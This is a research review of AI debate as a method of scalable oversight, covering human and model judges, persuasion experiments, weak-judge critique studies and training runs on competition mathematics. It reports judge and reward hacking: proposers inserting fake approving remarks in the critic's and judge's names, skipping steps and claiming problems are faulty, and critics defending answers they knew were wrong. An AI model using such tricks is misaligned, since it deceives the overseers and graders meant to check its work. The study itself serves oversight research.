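*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Maria Victoria Carro and colleagues, October 2026) sets up the conflict between belief and truth more directly. The researchers wrote 100 pairs of statements, one true and one false in each, about ten scientific and technological developments that most people know little about. Each pair was linked to a broader belief. For example, someone who thinks that supersonic airliners never existed is likely to believe that American policy in the 1970s dealt only with exploratory research. The researchers recruited people so that about half began with the false broader belief. Each person then read one debate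 between two copies of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5. Each debater had three turns of at most 100 words.

Accuracy rose from 41.3 to 57.6 per cent among people who read debates, a significant gain, and fell from 51.3 to 48.8 per cent among people who talked to a consultant. The debate percentages fit a group of 92 people, of whom 38 were right beforehand and 53 afterwards, so the gain reflects a net change of about 15 people. The debate group also started well below the consultancy group, and some of its gain may have come from people who had guessed badly and then guessed again.

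| Experiment | Turns | Accuracy with debate | Accuracy in the comparison group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recchia and colleagues | One argument per answer, then a conversation with a model | 73% at the end | 69% at the end, with the conversation only |
| Rahman and colleagues | Three rounds, with questions from the judge | 63% before, 70% after | 61% before, 60% after an assigned consultant |
| Carro and colleagues | Three turns per debater | 41% before, 58% after | 51% before, 49% after an assigned consultant |

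A judge who is right 58 per cent of the time on a question with two answers does little better than chance. Carro and colleagues found two ways to raise accuracy. In a larger sample that included people who later discussed their answers, accuracy rose from 61 to 74 per cent when they counted only verdicts in which judges said they were at least 75 per cent confident. When they combined several people's verdicts and gave confident votes more weight, the groups' accuracy was 45.8 per cent before the debates and 65.3 per cent after them. Letting people discuss the debate brought no further improvement.

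Before reading any debate, language models did much better than people on the same questions. Without instructions to hold a particular belief, Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-5.2 were right about 85 per cent of the time and Gemini 3 Flash 93 per cent. A person who asked one of these models and received an honest reply would have done far better than the people who read a debate. Debate is meant for cases in which nobody can assume that the reply is honest, and the experiment did not include a model whose honesty was in doubt. Still, a debate on general knowledge has to do better than asking a model directly, which already works well.

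The results were mixed when models acted as judges. Debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy to 90 per cent and lowered Claude Sonnet 4's to 79 per cent, though the fall narrowly missed significance. When the researchers wrote a false belief into the judges' instructions, Claude Sonnet 4's accuracy fell from 13 to 8 per cent after the debate, while Gemini 2.5 Pro's rose from 4 to 20 per cent. Copies of Claude Sonnet 4 given a true belief improved slightly. Replacing human judges with models therefore doesn't remove the problem of prior beliefs, although a belief written into a prompt may affect a judge differently from one a person has held for years.

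### Whether opposition cancels persuasion

AI systems have become very good at changing people's minds, which could make debate more necessary or more dangerous. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, ran four experiments with almost 19,000 conversations. In the first experiment, people rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, chatted with a persuader for a median of 14 minutes, and rated it again. Elite competitive debaters, four of them world champions, moved people's ratings 8.3 points more than a neutral chat did. AI systems moved them 4.6 points more than the debaters did.

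The AI systems' advantage seems to come from saying more. They wrote 294 words per message, compared with the debaters' 54, and made about 37 checkable claims per conversation. When the researchers held the AI to the length and speed of the debaters' messages, it made about 12 claims and was no more persuasive than debaters who had practised against it. Across the groups of persuaders, the average number of claims closely predicted how much people changed their views. The number of accurate claims predicted this less well, and people showed almost no sign of noticing when a persuader's claims were false.

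Those who favour debate can accept all of this and reply that nobody was arguing back. In a debate, an equally persuasive opponent argues for the opposite verdict, so the two sides' skill should cancel out and the facts should decide the outcome. Khan and colleagues and Arnesen and colleagues found some support for this in the story experiments, where judges became more accurate as debaters became more persuasive, but not as unopposed consultants became more persuasive.

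Engels and colleagues reported a similar pattern in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (2025), using models as both debaters and judges on questions from TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions. The debaters' success against the judge stayed constant as they became more capable, while the judge's success increased with its own ability. The researchers considered this promising because it suggests that a good judge could keep up with much more persuasive debaters. The researchers also assumed that both debaters would faithfully argue their side.

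If the arguments of two equally skilled advocates cancel out exactly, the judge keeps the opinion they started with, even if it is wrong. Debate improves a verdict only if the true side has something the false side cannot match, such as a document that contains what the advocate says it does. In the story experiments, certified quotations gave the true side this advantage.

The opposing view is that the more persuasive case wins whether or not it is true. *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (Jiang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes this as a basic tension in debate, because debaters have an incentive to persuade the judge, which may not favor the truth. The finding that people barely noticed false claims makes this worry more serious, since a debater that invents facts would lose nothing unless its opponent exposed them. Using the verdicts as training rewards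 would add the risk of judge hacking.

The persuasion experiments are better evidence about consultancy than about debate, because only one side argued. They also dealt with policy proposals, which have no correct answer, so changing someone's rating doesn't necessarily mean misleading them. The effects also faded. Among participants whom Hackenburg and colleagues contacted again after a median of ten months, a shift of 12.9 points had shrunk to 1.9. This does little to reduce the concern for debate, because the judge gives a verdict straight after reading.

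The volume of argument matters most when each side speaks once. Suppose a proposer supports a wrong answer with 37 claims, and the critic has 100 words, enough to refute perhaps three of them. If the answer depends on a single claim, the critic can attack that one and win. If the answer rests on all 37 together, the judge sees 34 claims that nobody has disputed and may take them as true. A word limit for the proposer would help, and Carro and colleagues' limit of 100 words per turn removed most of the advantage of writing more. However, a sound argument may need more space than a limit allows.

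When each side writes a single statement at the same time, neither can point out the other's false claims. This may be why the two arguments in Recchia and colleagues' first experiment made people more hesitant without making them clearly better at telling when the model was wrong. None of these experiments tested the answer-and-critique design on judges with prior beliefs, and the studies of such judges did not use debaters optimised to persuade.

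### Facts that a source can settle

Single-turn debate is best suited to factual questions that can be settled by one source the judge can open. One question in Carro and colleagues' study was whether an aircraft accident in 2000 involved a commercial flight or a test flight. If a critic names the accident report, the judge can check it, and the judge's general opinion about supersonic travel no longer matters much. *Adversarial Scalable Oversight for Truthfulness*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, includes the rule that debaters should support factual claims with evidence, such as links to scientific papers or code that the judge can run.

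People can have access to the right source and still apply it wrongly. In Recchia and colleagues' study, many of the questions on evidence law had answers in legal rules that participants could find online. One participant read about the exceptions to the rule against hearsay, concluded that several of them applied, and became more confident in a wrong answer. A critic could briefly point out the condition that the case failed to meet, and a layperson could sometimes confirm this easily. But if the dispute is about how courts interpret that condition, a layperson can't settle it from the text of the rule.

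Medical and scientific claims vary in the same way. The claim that one trial found no benefit from a drug is easy to check against that trial. The claim that the drug doesn't work depends on all the trials, and in almost any large literature a critic can find a real study that supports the other side. If the proposer correctly says that a drug lowers blood pressure and the critic quotes a real trial that found no effect, the proposer can't reply that the trial had 40 patients and that ten larger ones disagree. A judge who already distrusts the drug then has a plausible reason to reject the correct answer. The COVID-19 claims in Rahman and colleagues' study came with an expert verdict, but the debates ran for three rounds, which left room for such a reply.

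Some judges may also distrust the source. Someone who thinks medical journals hide the truth about vaccines has no reason to change their mind when a critic cites one. The sceptical judges in the COVID-19 experiment improved by 7 points after debates that cited journal articles, so people who doubt the consensus do not always distrust journals this much. The researchers did not report whether the citations caused the improvement.

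Single-turn debate is poorly suited to questions of value. Whether governments should have closed schools in 2020 depends partly on how many infections the closures prevented, and partly on how much lost schooling one would accept to prevent them. A critic can correct a false infection figure, but two informed people can agree on every fact and still reach opposite verdicts, so there is no right answer against which to measure the judge's accuracy. Most of the policy proposals in the persuasion experiments were of this kind, so the more persuasive side could win without anyone having made a mistake. Single-turn debate may still help with the factual part of such a question if the supervisor can separate it from the rest.

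## Programming tasks, visual puzzles and formal proofs with a weaker model as judge

A judge with no prior opinion may see the whole problem and still be unable to tell whether an answer is right. In 2026, two groups of researchers tested whether a critique helps a weaker model in that position. Both used tasks with verifiable answers and existing models, with no additional training.

### Five pairs of models

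*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* describes experiments with five pairs of models, in which the stronger model acted as both proposer and critic and the weaker one acted as judge. Three pairs worked on 976 problems from CodeContests+, a collection of programming-contest problems with hidden tests. The other two worked on the 120 evaluation puzzles of ARC-AGI-2. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids, and the solver has to infer the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, then apply it to a new grid. An answer is correct only if every cell matches.

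The proposer wrote an answer. The critic worked through it and said whether it agreed and why. In the full debate, the proposer and the critic then made two speeches each before the judge ruled. In the short version, a single-turn debate, the judge ruled straight after the critic's first response. The main baseline was open consultancy, in which only the proposer spoke. The researchers also tested the judge with only the answer.

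They scored the judge by macro-F1 instead of accuracy, because consultancy makes judges more inclined to agree and most of the answers were right. Suppose 60 of 100 answers are right. One judge accepts all 100, and another accepts 36 of the right answers and 16 of the wrong ones. Both judges are 60 per cent accurate, but the first tells us nothing about any particular answer. F1 measures how well a judge uses one kind of verdict:

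F1 = 2 × (correct uses of the verdict) / (2 × (correct uses of the verdict) + all errors).

Both judges make 40 errors. The first never gives the verdict "wrong", so its F1 is 0 for "wrong" and 120/160, or 0.75, for "right". The second judge's F1 is 72/112, or 0.64, for "right" and 48/88, or 0.55, for "wrong". Macro-F1, the average of a judge's two F1 scores, is about 0.38 for the first judge and 0.59 for the second.

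The table shows how much debate changed macro-F1, in points (hundredths). The number after each open model's name is its size in billions of parameters. Alibaba makes Qwen, and gpt-oss is OpenAI's open model.

| Debater and judge | Task | Solved alone (debater, judge) | Full debate against consultancy | One critique against the bare answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B, Qwen3.5-35B | Code | 73.7%, 65.2% | +14.0 | +18.5 |
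| Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gemini 3 Flash | Puzzles | 62.5%, 12.5% | +14.0 | +17.7 |
| Claude Opus 4.6, Claude Opus 4.5 | Puzzles | 60.5%, 28.8% | +15.7 | +14.0 |
| gpt-oss-120B, gpt-oss-20B | Code | 67.7%, 59.0% | +1.4 | −1.6 |
| Qwen3.5-35B, Qwen3-4B | Code | 65.2%, 52.0% | −0.2 | +2.3 |

Only the gains in the first three rows are statistically significant. In the three pairs that gained, the judge gave the same verdict after one critique as after the full debate on 94 to 99 per cent of questions. For the Claude pair, the extra speeches roughly doubled the cost of judging a puzzle, from $0.76 to $1.55.

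Debate improved on consultancy mostly because the judge rejected more wrong answers. The Claude proposer got 47 of 119 puzzles wrong, and its judge accepted 33 of these wrong answers after consultancy and 22 after debate. The judge also rejected fewer right answers after debate, one instead of three. In the larger Qwen pair, the share of all verdicts that accepted a wrong answer fell from 16.0 to 8.7 per cent. Adding a second consultant with its own answer and defence did not close the gap with debate in the Qwen pairs, so the critic contributed more than extra text.

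The 14-point gain on code is partly due to the original prompt, which told the judge to distrust the proposer's defence and build its own test of the program. A small judge that heard only one side often made mistakes by following this advice. In one debate, both debaters correctly said that a program worked, but the judge ruled against it, claiming that it overwrote the last item of a list by using the index −1, although the line above prevents this. When the researchers shortened the prompt, consultancy improved from 0.69 to 0.77 and debate barely moved, so the gap shrank to 7.3 points. They treat 7.3 as the reliable figure for this pair. They did not repeat the puzzle experiments with a shorter prompt, so those gains might shrink too.

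### A critic that may agree

The critic in these experiments could endorse the answer, and its instructions said that both debaters could win. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) explain in the paper's accompanying blog post, *When does debate help a weak judge?*, that they gave the critic this freedom to make the comparison with open consultancy fair, since the consultant there also chooses its side. One reader replied that this setup was a "scaffolded grader" rather than adversarial debate, and that research on overseeing untrustworthy systems should test adversarial debate.

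The results from the Claude pair support this objection. The judge was 33 points more likely to accept a right answer after seeing the critic's opening than after seeing the answer alone, but also 8.5 points more likely to accept a wrong one. Without the critic, this judge rejected many right answers to puzzles it could not solve, and the critic's agreement led it to accept more of them. A critic that had to object could not have helped in this way. In the larger Qwen pair, the critic's opening made the judge 35 points less likely to accept a wrong answer and hardly changed how often it accepted right ones, which is the effect an adversarial critic is meant to have.

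Two debates that the paper presents as successes are odd examples of criticism. In one, a program had to build a tree of n nodes whose branch sizes add up to a number s, or print "No" if no such tree exists. The smallest possible total is 2n − 1, but the program used n as its lower limit. Given n = 3 and s = 3, it printed a tree whose total is 5 instead of "No". The paper's summary credits the critic with pointing out the problem with the limit, but in the full transcript the critic declared the program correct. While preparing its first speech, the critic worked out that the limit was wrong, then recalled an instruction not to abandon its position and kept defending the program. The judge found the failing case. The critic's private reasoning may have leaked into the debate, since the proposer's next speech answers a worry about this limit that the critic had not raised in its official statement.

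In the other example, the proposer filled a 20-by-20 grid with the puzzle's input in the top-left corner, mirrored copies beside and below it, and a second copy of the input in the bottom-right corner. After consultancy, the judge found that the rows matched this description and accepted the grid, which had 165 wrong cells. In the debate, the critic considered whether the second copy was a mistake, but dropped the objection and agreed with the proposer. The judge returned to the objection and found that the input appears only once in every training output.

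Both judges reached the right verdict by checking for themselves, with some help from doubts that the critic had set aside. The examples also suggest that forbidding critics to change sides was a drawback. A critic that discovers an error after endorsing an answer should be able to say so.

Another objection was that debate could have raised the macro-F1 score just by making judges accept fewer answers. Macro-F1 is higher for judges that divide their verdicts evenly, even when they are guessing. If half of the answers are right, a judge that accepts 90 per cent of all answers at random scores about 0.40, and one that tosses a coin scores 0.5. Elasky and colleagues calculated that this effect explains about one point of the 14-point gain for the larger Qwen pair. Plain accuracy rose too, by 7.6 points for that pair and by about 11 for each of the pairs that worked on puzzles. In these pairs,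 the gap between how often judges accepted right answers and how often they accepted wrong ones also widened, which is what matters when verdicts serve as rewards.

### When the critique helped

*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* explains the split between the pairs with two conditions. The critic must be better than the unaided judge at telling right answers from wrong ones, and the judge must check what the critic says, not just summarise it.

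The critic's advantage over the judge, or critic-judge gap, predicts the results better than how much better the debater is at checking answers than at producing them. Every debater was better at checking, and models that solved 60 to 74 per cent of problems classified 76 to 91 per cent of answers correctly. But debate did not help in every pair. In the gpt-oss pair, the critic was slightly worse than the judge working from the bare answer, and in the smaller Qwen pair it was only 0.7 points better.

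Another experiment changed the gap between judge and debaters directly, by replacing the judge in the larger Qwen pair's debates with a model as large as the debaters. With the bare answer, the stronger judge scored 0.80 and the original judge 0.66. With one critique, both scored 0.85, so the benefit of the critique fell from 18.5 points to 4.6. This is good evidence that one critique raises a weak judge to roughly the critic's own level and little further.

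In one example from the gpt-oss pair, the judge failed to check the code. The program printed 4 when its input was zero, but the correct output was 1. The critic pointed to this input, although it misquoted the program's output as 0. The judge could have confirmed that the program was wrong by working through three lines of code. Instead, it drew up a table in which the program printed 1 because of a special rule for zero that did not exist, and it accepted the program with 99 per cent confidence.

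The researchers had a Claude model read a sample of correct verdicts and record whether the judge had checked anything itself.

| Pair | Consultancy | Bare answer | Full debate | One critique |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B, Qwen3.5-35B | 99% | 94% | 98% | 97% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gemini 3 Flash | 88% | 78% | 91% | 100% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, Claude Opus 4.5 | 100% | 98% | 100% | 100% |
| gpt-oss-120B, gpt-oss-20B | 82% | 67% | 31% | 16% |
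| Qwen3.5-35B, Qwen3-4B | 67% | 61% | 53% | 25% |

In the pairs that gained nothing, adding a critic made the judge check less. The judge seems to have relied on the critique instead of doing its own work. The fall from 67 to 16 per cent is far too large to be sampling error, but nobody compared the Claude model's labels with a human reader's.

The table also leaves out wrong verdicts. Elasky and colleagues found that in the larger Qwen pair, the judge's recall (the share of answers of a given kind that it labels correctly) was 0.88 when the critic was right and 0.47 when it was wrong. They concluded that the judge was probably "just rubber stamping" much of the time. Part of the drop must come from the questions, since those that fool a critic also tend to be hard for a judge. Still, a judge that checks 97 per cent of its correct verdicts but accepts the critic's mistakes about half the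 time is not much of a safeguard against a bad critic. The evidence that the critic must be better than the judge is therefore stronger than the evidence that the judge's checking protects it from the critic's mistakes.

The condition is only a hypothesis, because it rests on five pairs and the researchers noticed it in the same data that it explains. Both unsuccessful pairs failed both parts of the condition, so the experiments don't show what would happen with a strong critic and a lazy judge, or with a diligent judge and a mediocre critic. They also could have missed gains smaller than about 3 to 5 points in those two pairs. In every pair, the judge and the critic came from the same family of models. A reader suggested that related models might understand each other's arguments better, but might also miss the same errors. The researchers thought the second effect was more likely and planned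 to test judges from other families.

They recommend measuring the gap on a small set of answers with known marks before relying on debate. This measurement is possible only where an answer key exists.

### The same test on mathematics

The paper left out mathematics, but Elasky and colleagues added it to their post in June 2026, using more than 700 competition problems for each of three pairs.

| Pair | Consultancy | Full debate | Bare answer | One critique |
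|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B, Qwen3.5-35B | 0.535 | 0.690 | 0.641 | 0.709 |
| gpt-oss-120B, gpt-oss-20B | 0.682 | 0.746 | 0.750 | 0.727 |
| Qwen3.5-35B, Qwen3-4B | 0.541 | 0.575 | 0.625 | 0.625 |

They count the first two pairs as successes because full debate beat consultancy. But on these problems judges did worse with consultancy than with no speeches, because the proposer's defence persuaded them to accept wrong answers. Debate could therefore beat consultancy without improving on no speeches. The natural comparison for a single critique is the same judge seeing only the answer. On that comparison, only the larger Qwen pair gained, by about 7 points.

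Marking is also a problem in mathematics. In the researchers' pilot debates, one critic endorsed a wrong final answer of 300 to a problem about sharing out candy and called the derivation sound. In another debate, the final answer was right, but the critic accepted the step the whole argument depended on without checking it. Marking only the final answer counts this as a success for the critic.

### Simulating training with a tree of answers

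Even if a judge gives better verdicts on a fixed set of answers, training a model against it may not produce better answers, because the model may learn to exploit the judge's mistakes. Training a large model to test this is expensive. Arcadia Alignment, whose scalable oversight team published its first results in 2026, instead simulated the effect of training with best-of-N, which means sampling many answers from an ordinary model and keeping the ones the judge scored highest.

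Suppose a model gives three answers to a question, and only answer A is right. A critic writes two critiques of each answer. The judge reads each answer with each of its critiques and scores how likely the answer is to be right. The numbers in this example are invented.

| Answer | Judge's score with no critique | With critique 1 | With critique 2 | Average of the two | Lower of the two |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
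| A (right) | 0.6 | 0.7 | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.5 |
| B (wrong) | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.35 | 0.1 |
| C (wrong) | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.25 | 0.2 |

Best-of-n means drawing n answers at random from the pool, with repeats allowed, and keeping the one with the highest score. If the pool has N answers and an answer ranks r-th from the bottom, the chance of keeping it is

(r/N)ⁿ − ((r − 1)/N)ⁿ.

With n = 1, each answer is equally likely to be chosen and accuracy is 33 per cent. With n = 10 and no critique, the incorrect answer B ranks highest and wins 98 per cent of the time. The judge's average score rises from 0.57 to 0.80, while accuracy falls to about 2 per cent. This is a small example of judge hacking, in which n represents the strength of optimisation during training.

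With one randomly chosen critique from an ordinary critic, answer A has the highest average score from the judge, so accuracy is 98 per cent with n = 10. To simulate a trained critic as well, the researchers pick the critique that lowers the judge's score the most. The last column of the example shows the result, and A still wins.

In the real experiment, each question had 50 answers, 50 critiques of each answer and 20 rebuttals of each critique, which took more than 52,000 model calls and about $500 per question. The proposer and critic were both Claude Sonnet 4.6, answering without a separate reasoning stage. The main judge, Qwen3.6-35B, had to reply "yes" or "no", and its probability of saying "yes" was the score. Unlike the critics in the five pairs, this critic was told to attack every answer and never concede, so the experiment covers the adversarial case the reader had asked for.

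Arcadia Alignment regards success in this simulation as necessary but not sufficient for success in real training. The simulation selects answers separately for each question, so it cannot show a model learning a trick that fools the judge on every question, as could happen in real training. The method does apply real pressure, though, because picking the best of ten answers was enough to produce judge hacking in some settings.

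### What one critique changed in each domain

The main results cover 28 questions from three collections. LiveCodeBench contains programming-contest problems, and ARC-AGI-1, the easier predecessor of ARC-AGI-2, contains visual puzzles. The miniF2F questions require proofs of competition-style theorems in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step. The researchers chose questions that Sonnet 4.6 answered correctly on more than 5 but at most 60 per cent of attempts, so that accuracy had room to rise.

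On the programming problems, selecting answers by the judge's score alone raised the judge's approval but lowered accuracy. Adding a single critique lowered approval and raised accuracy, and a rebuttal raised accuracy again. On the puzzles, selecting by the judge's score alone raised accuracy by 20 points, and adding the critique and rebuttal raised it further.

On the Lean proofs, a critique also countered judge hacking, but a rebuttal partly reversed this effect. Accuracy then fell while the judge's approval rose, which means the rebuttals persuaded the judge to accept proofs that do not work.

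To test whether debate helped only by adding text, the researchers gave the proposer extra thinking space equal in length to the longest debate. Debate still did better on programs and puzzles, but extra thinking did better on Lean proofs. The researchers suggest that those proofs depend mostly on long, uninterrupted work by one model. A repeat with 30 randomly chosen questions gave broadly the same pattern, as did a check on the programming problems with a judge that could reason before answering. However, that judge gave better guidance when it had no critique to read.

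Rebuttals helped on programs and puzzles but changed nothing in the five pairs, possibly because the critics differed. In the five pairs, the critic could think first and could agree. The Arcadia critic had to object to everything and had no time to think, so it often listed several supposed flaws and withdrew them one by one before reaching a real one. The researchers noticed that this made the judge suspicious even of the real flaw. A rebuttal is useful for clearing away such false objections. If this explanation is right, the need for a rebuttal depends on the quality of the critic as much as on the domain. No experiment has yet tested this by changing only the critic.

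The researchers did not test why rebuttals hurt on Lean, but the rebuttal prompts suggest a reason. On programming problems, the prompt asked the proposer to trace its code step by step on the critic's example, which the judge could follow. On Lean, it asked the proposer to explain that a step closes the goal, or that a disputed lemma exists in the library of known results. A confident claim like this sounds the same whether or not it is true, and the judge could not run Lean to check it.

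### Why a better critic made no difference

Choosing the most damaging of ten critiques made almost no difference to accuracy in any of the three domains. Selection affects accuracy only when it changes the ranking of the answers. In the invented tree, the ordinary critic already ranks the right answer first, so a harsher one cannot improve the result.

Arcadia Alignment leaves open the possibility that training a critic helps. The questions may have been too easy, or the selection of answers too mild, for a stronger critic to make a difference. Picking extreme critiques from a limited pool also makes the estimates noisier, which could hide a small benefit. In a comment under the post, a reader separated two effects of having more critiques. Averaging the judge's scores over several ordinary critiques helped a lot, while picking the harshest critique added little, except on programming problems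 with a rebuttal. For someone using debate to check an answer, this suggests asking for several independent critiques and averaging the verdicts.

Selecting critiques did help on five of the ten programming problems, because strong critiques sometimes included an input on which the program failed. One of these problems asks how many random steps a walker needs, on average, to visit every point of a star-shaped network. The proposer had guessed a formula that happened to fit the problem's only worked example. For a star with two arms of length one, the formula gives 6. One critique also gave 6 and described the formula as accidentally right in that case, which left the judge 59 per cent confident in the program. Another critique gave the true value as 4, and the judge's confidence fell to zero.

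The true value is 5, because the walker takes one step to an end, one back to the middle, and then three more on average to reach the other end. The critic was right in the second critique that the formula fails on this input, but got the arithmetic wrong, and the judge rejected the program without noticing. A judge persuaded by an incorrect number could just as easily reject a correct program.

On another problem, no critique found a failing input, and selecting the harshest one made things worse. The program looked for the cheapest mix of two kinds of machine using a shortcut that can miss it when costs rise in steps. The critic correctly described this weakness in general terms, tried two examples that the program handled, and then asserted that a failing case must exist. An honest debater facing an obfuscated argument is in the same position, sure that there is an error but unable to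 show where.

### Failing inputs, mismatched grids and steps in a proof

In all three domains a flaw can be stated in a sentence, but the judge needs different skills to confirm it.

| Domain | What the critic can point to | What the judge must do to confirm it | How a false objection tends to look |
|---|---|---|---|
| Programs | An input that gives the wrong output | Work out what the program prints and what it should print | A mistaken trace of correct code |
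| Puzzles | A cell or training example that breaks the proposed rule | Compare cells across grids | A misread cell |
| Lean proofs | A step that fails, or a lemma that does not exist | Predict how Lean will respond, and know its library | A claim that a valid step fails |

Programs look like the best case, but neither group let its judge run them, so the judge has to trace the code by hand and also know the right output, as the star-shaped network shows. Critics exploited this, intentionally or not. In the five-pair experiments, critics wrongly objected to a correct program in 3.0 to 10.7 per cent of cases, often with a plausible but mistaken trace. One critic left out a line that updates a counter, concluded that a working program printed −1, and repeated the trace after the proposer pointed out the missing line.

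False objections were much rarer on the puzzles, at 0.8 to 1.7 per cent, probably because an invented rule has to match several worked examples that the judge can see. Missed flaws were a larger problem there. When judges accepted a wrong grid, they had nearly always adopted the proposer's rule and checked the grid against it, as in the puzzle with the mirrored copies. Critics made the same mistake. A critic can help most on such a puzzle by naming a training example that the rule fails to reproduce, because that returns the argument to evidence that neither side controls.

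In theory, Lean proofs should suit debate, because the proposer writes out every step and one wrong step invalidates the proof. But a reader can't always check a step that Lean can. For example, a single command may make Lean search for a combination of inequalities that proves the goal, and nobody can tell from reading the command whether the search will succeed. A judge without access to the library also can't check a critic's claim that a lemma doesn't exist, just as a judge can't check a claim about what a hidden text leaves out. Debate can therefore work poorly even in a domain with very exact rules, if the judge can't apply them.

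### Reasons to debate where a test exists

The hidden tests and the Lean checker give better verdicts than any judge in these experiments, so debate on these tasks is mainly useful as a test of debate itself. Arcadia Alignment argues that if debate can't improve answers on tasks of this kind, it will almost certainly fail on fuzzy ones. This argument is reasonable for programs, where flaws are easy to show. It is less convincing for Lean, where the difficulty was knowing how a particular piece of software behaves, which a judge of essays or research plans doesn't need to know. Success on programs also doesn't guarantee success on fuzzy tasks, because a critic of a research plan can't point to an input that makes it fail.

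Debate may still be useful where tests exist but are incomplete or wrong. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* reports an example from BigCodeBench, a widely used set of 1,140 Python tasks that the researchers had tried in earlier experiments. One task asks for a series of dates with both ends included, so 1 to 10 January should give ten dates, but the test expected nine. Both debaters wrote programs that returned ten, and the judge accepted them, but they failed the test. Debate would appear to have misled the judge in an experiment scored by such tests.

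The researchers then used the debate transcripts to look for faults in the benchmark, reasoning that disagreement between careful debaters suggests an unclear question. Language models reviewed the transcripts, specifications and tests, and flagged problems in 646 of the 1,140 tasks, most often an ambiguous specification. The review independently found nine of ten much-discussed faults that users had reported publicly. Some flagged tasks may not be faulty, but finding faults this way is a practical use for debate in a domain that already has tests.

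In everyday programming, a judge could often expose a false trace by running the code, but would still need to know what the program should have printed. When the request is vague, a test cannot supply that answer, and reasonable people may disagree about it.

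## Training on competition mathematics

The simulated training on programs, puzzles and Lean proofs could not show whether a model would learn new ways to fool the judge. Actually training the debaters is a stronger test. Two groups did this in 2026, both using competition mathematics, where a program can check the final answers.

Kenton and colleagues published the larger experiment in August. Without a critic, the proposer soon learned to fool the judge, and its accuracy fell. With one critique per solution, the judge's verdicts stayed reliable for much longer, and the proposer reached a slightly higher accuracy and kept it. The other experiment used smaller models and easier problems. The proposer improved there too, but the critic learned to persuade the judge to reject correct answers.

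### How the training worked

Kenton and colleagues started with a single model of the same class as Gemini 2.5 Flash and had it play both debaters, with one prompt for the proposer and another for the critic. The judge was the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite. The problems resemble those of the American Invitational Mathematics Examination, a contest for strong secondary-school students. Working alone, the judge solved about 66 per cent of them. The proposer started slightly below that level and overtook the judge after a little training, so the setup resembles a company using an older model to supervise a newer one.

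For each problem, the software randomly chooses whether to train the proposer or the critic. To train the proposer, the model writes several independent solutions, each of which receives one critique. To train the critic, the model writes one solution and several independent critiques of it. The proposer's reward, r, is its share of the judge's eight votes, and the critic's reward is 1 − r. Training then makes the model more likely to produce the solutions or critiques that earned higher rewards than the others.

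Both debaters reasoned privately before writing, and the judge saw only the finished text. The researchers limited critiques to 50, 100 or 150 words, depending on the run, and deducted reward in proportion to any excess. Solutions had no length limit. The researchers told the judge to ignore persuasive language and to remember that the critic had been told to find flaws even in correct solutions.

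For comparison, the researchers ran ordinary RLAIF, without a critic. They also trained the proposer with rewards based on the answer key, 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. That run shows roughly how good the proposer could become if the reward were never mistaken.

### Two ways to fool a judge

Kenton and colleagues define reward hacking as a fall in the Matthews correlation coefficient, which measures how closely the judge's verdicts follow the truth. The table uses invented numbers to show why they preferred it to the proposer's reward. In each row, the proposer has given 70 right answers and 30 wrong ones.

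| Judge | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Proposer's average reward | Matthews coefficient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 62 | 6 | 0.68 | 0.67 |
| Fooled by the proposer | 69 | 24 | 0.93 | 0.33 |
| Fooled by the critic | 25 | 1 | 0.26 | 0.34 |

The proposer's reward rises if the proposer fools the judge or gets better at mathematics, and falls if the critic fools the judge or the proposer gets worse. A change in reward therefore doesn't show whether a debater is fooling the judge. The coefficient falls by about the same amount whichever debater fools the judge.

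### Training without a critic

Without a critic, the proposer's reward kept rising while the coefficient fell steadily. Accuracy rose at first, soon peaked and then declined.

The proposer's most common trick, as in the secretary problem, was to write approving remarks in the name of the critic and the judge. About 90 per cent of solutions contained such remarks 30 per cent of the way through training, and almost all did by 60 per cent. The proposer may have got the idea from its prompt, which included a warning that an opponent called Bob would examine the solution. It also adopted an authoritative tone, skipped steps and sometimes declared the problem itself faulty.

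During training, the judge's written evaluations shrank from about 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial. The judge was not trained, so the solutions must have caused this change. A judge that checks solutions carefully early in training may therefore stop checking them later.

*More Convincing, Not More Correct* (Zhou, 2026) found a more extreme case with Qwen3 models on GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems. The models had little room to reason, and only 20 per cent of their answers were right. Training raised the share of answers the judge accepted from 72 to 94 per cent, while accuracy stayed at 20 per cent. The wrong answers also fooled judges from other model families, and a strict panel of judges from three families still accepted 55 per cent of them. Using stronger judges or telling judges to redo the calculation did not solve the problem.

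Zhou points out that the gap between pass rate and accuracy cannot exceed 1 minus the accuracy. The gap can reach 80 points when accuracy is 20 per cent, but only 27 points when accuracy is 73 per cent, roughly where the Gemini proposer peaked without a critic. Judge hacking can therefore widen the gap most on hard tasks, where most answers are wrong and people most want help with supervision.

Tricks that fool the judge also seem to carry over to new problems more easily than mathematical skill does. When Kenton and colleagues used the answer key to reward the proposer, it received much more reward on the training problems than on problems it had never seen. The gap was much smaller when the judge supplied the reward. Cutting the training set to a fifth of its size widened the gap sharply with the answer key but only a little with the judge. The researchers suggest that a judge tends to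 make the same mistakes on every question, while much of mathematics is specific to the problem. They warn that a few exploitable problems could therefore teach the model a trick that it then uses widely.

Two attempts to protect the judge without a critic failed. When the judge compared two solutions and chose the better one, the proposer learned more quickly how to fool it. When the proposer had to write short numbered steps, accuracy peaked lower and then fell faster, perhaps because the format interfered with the reasoning. The second result is some evidence against the idea that written-out steps make a judge's work easier, but it doesn't test doubly-efficient debate, which relies on a critic to pick out the faulty step.

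### What one critique changed

Kenton and colleagues measured accuracy on problems that they had kept out of training.

| Source of the proposer's reward | Peak accuracy | Lower end of the 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Judge without a critic | 72.6% | 71.7% |
| Judge with one critique | 74.7% | 73.7% |
| Answer key | 77.3% | 75.9% |

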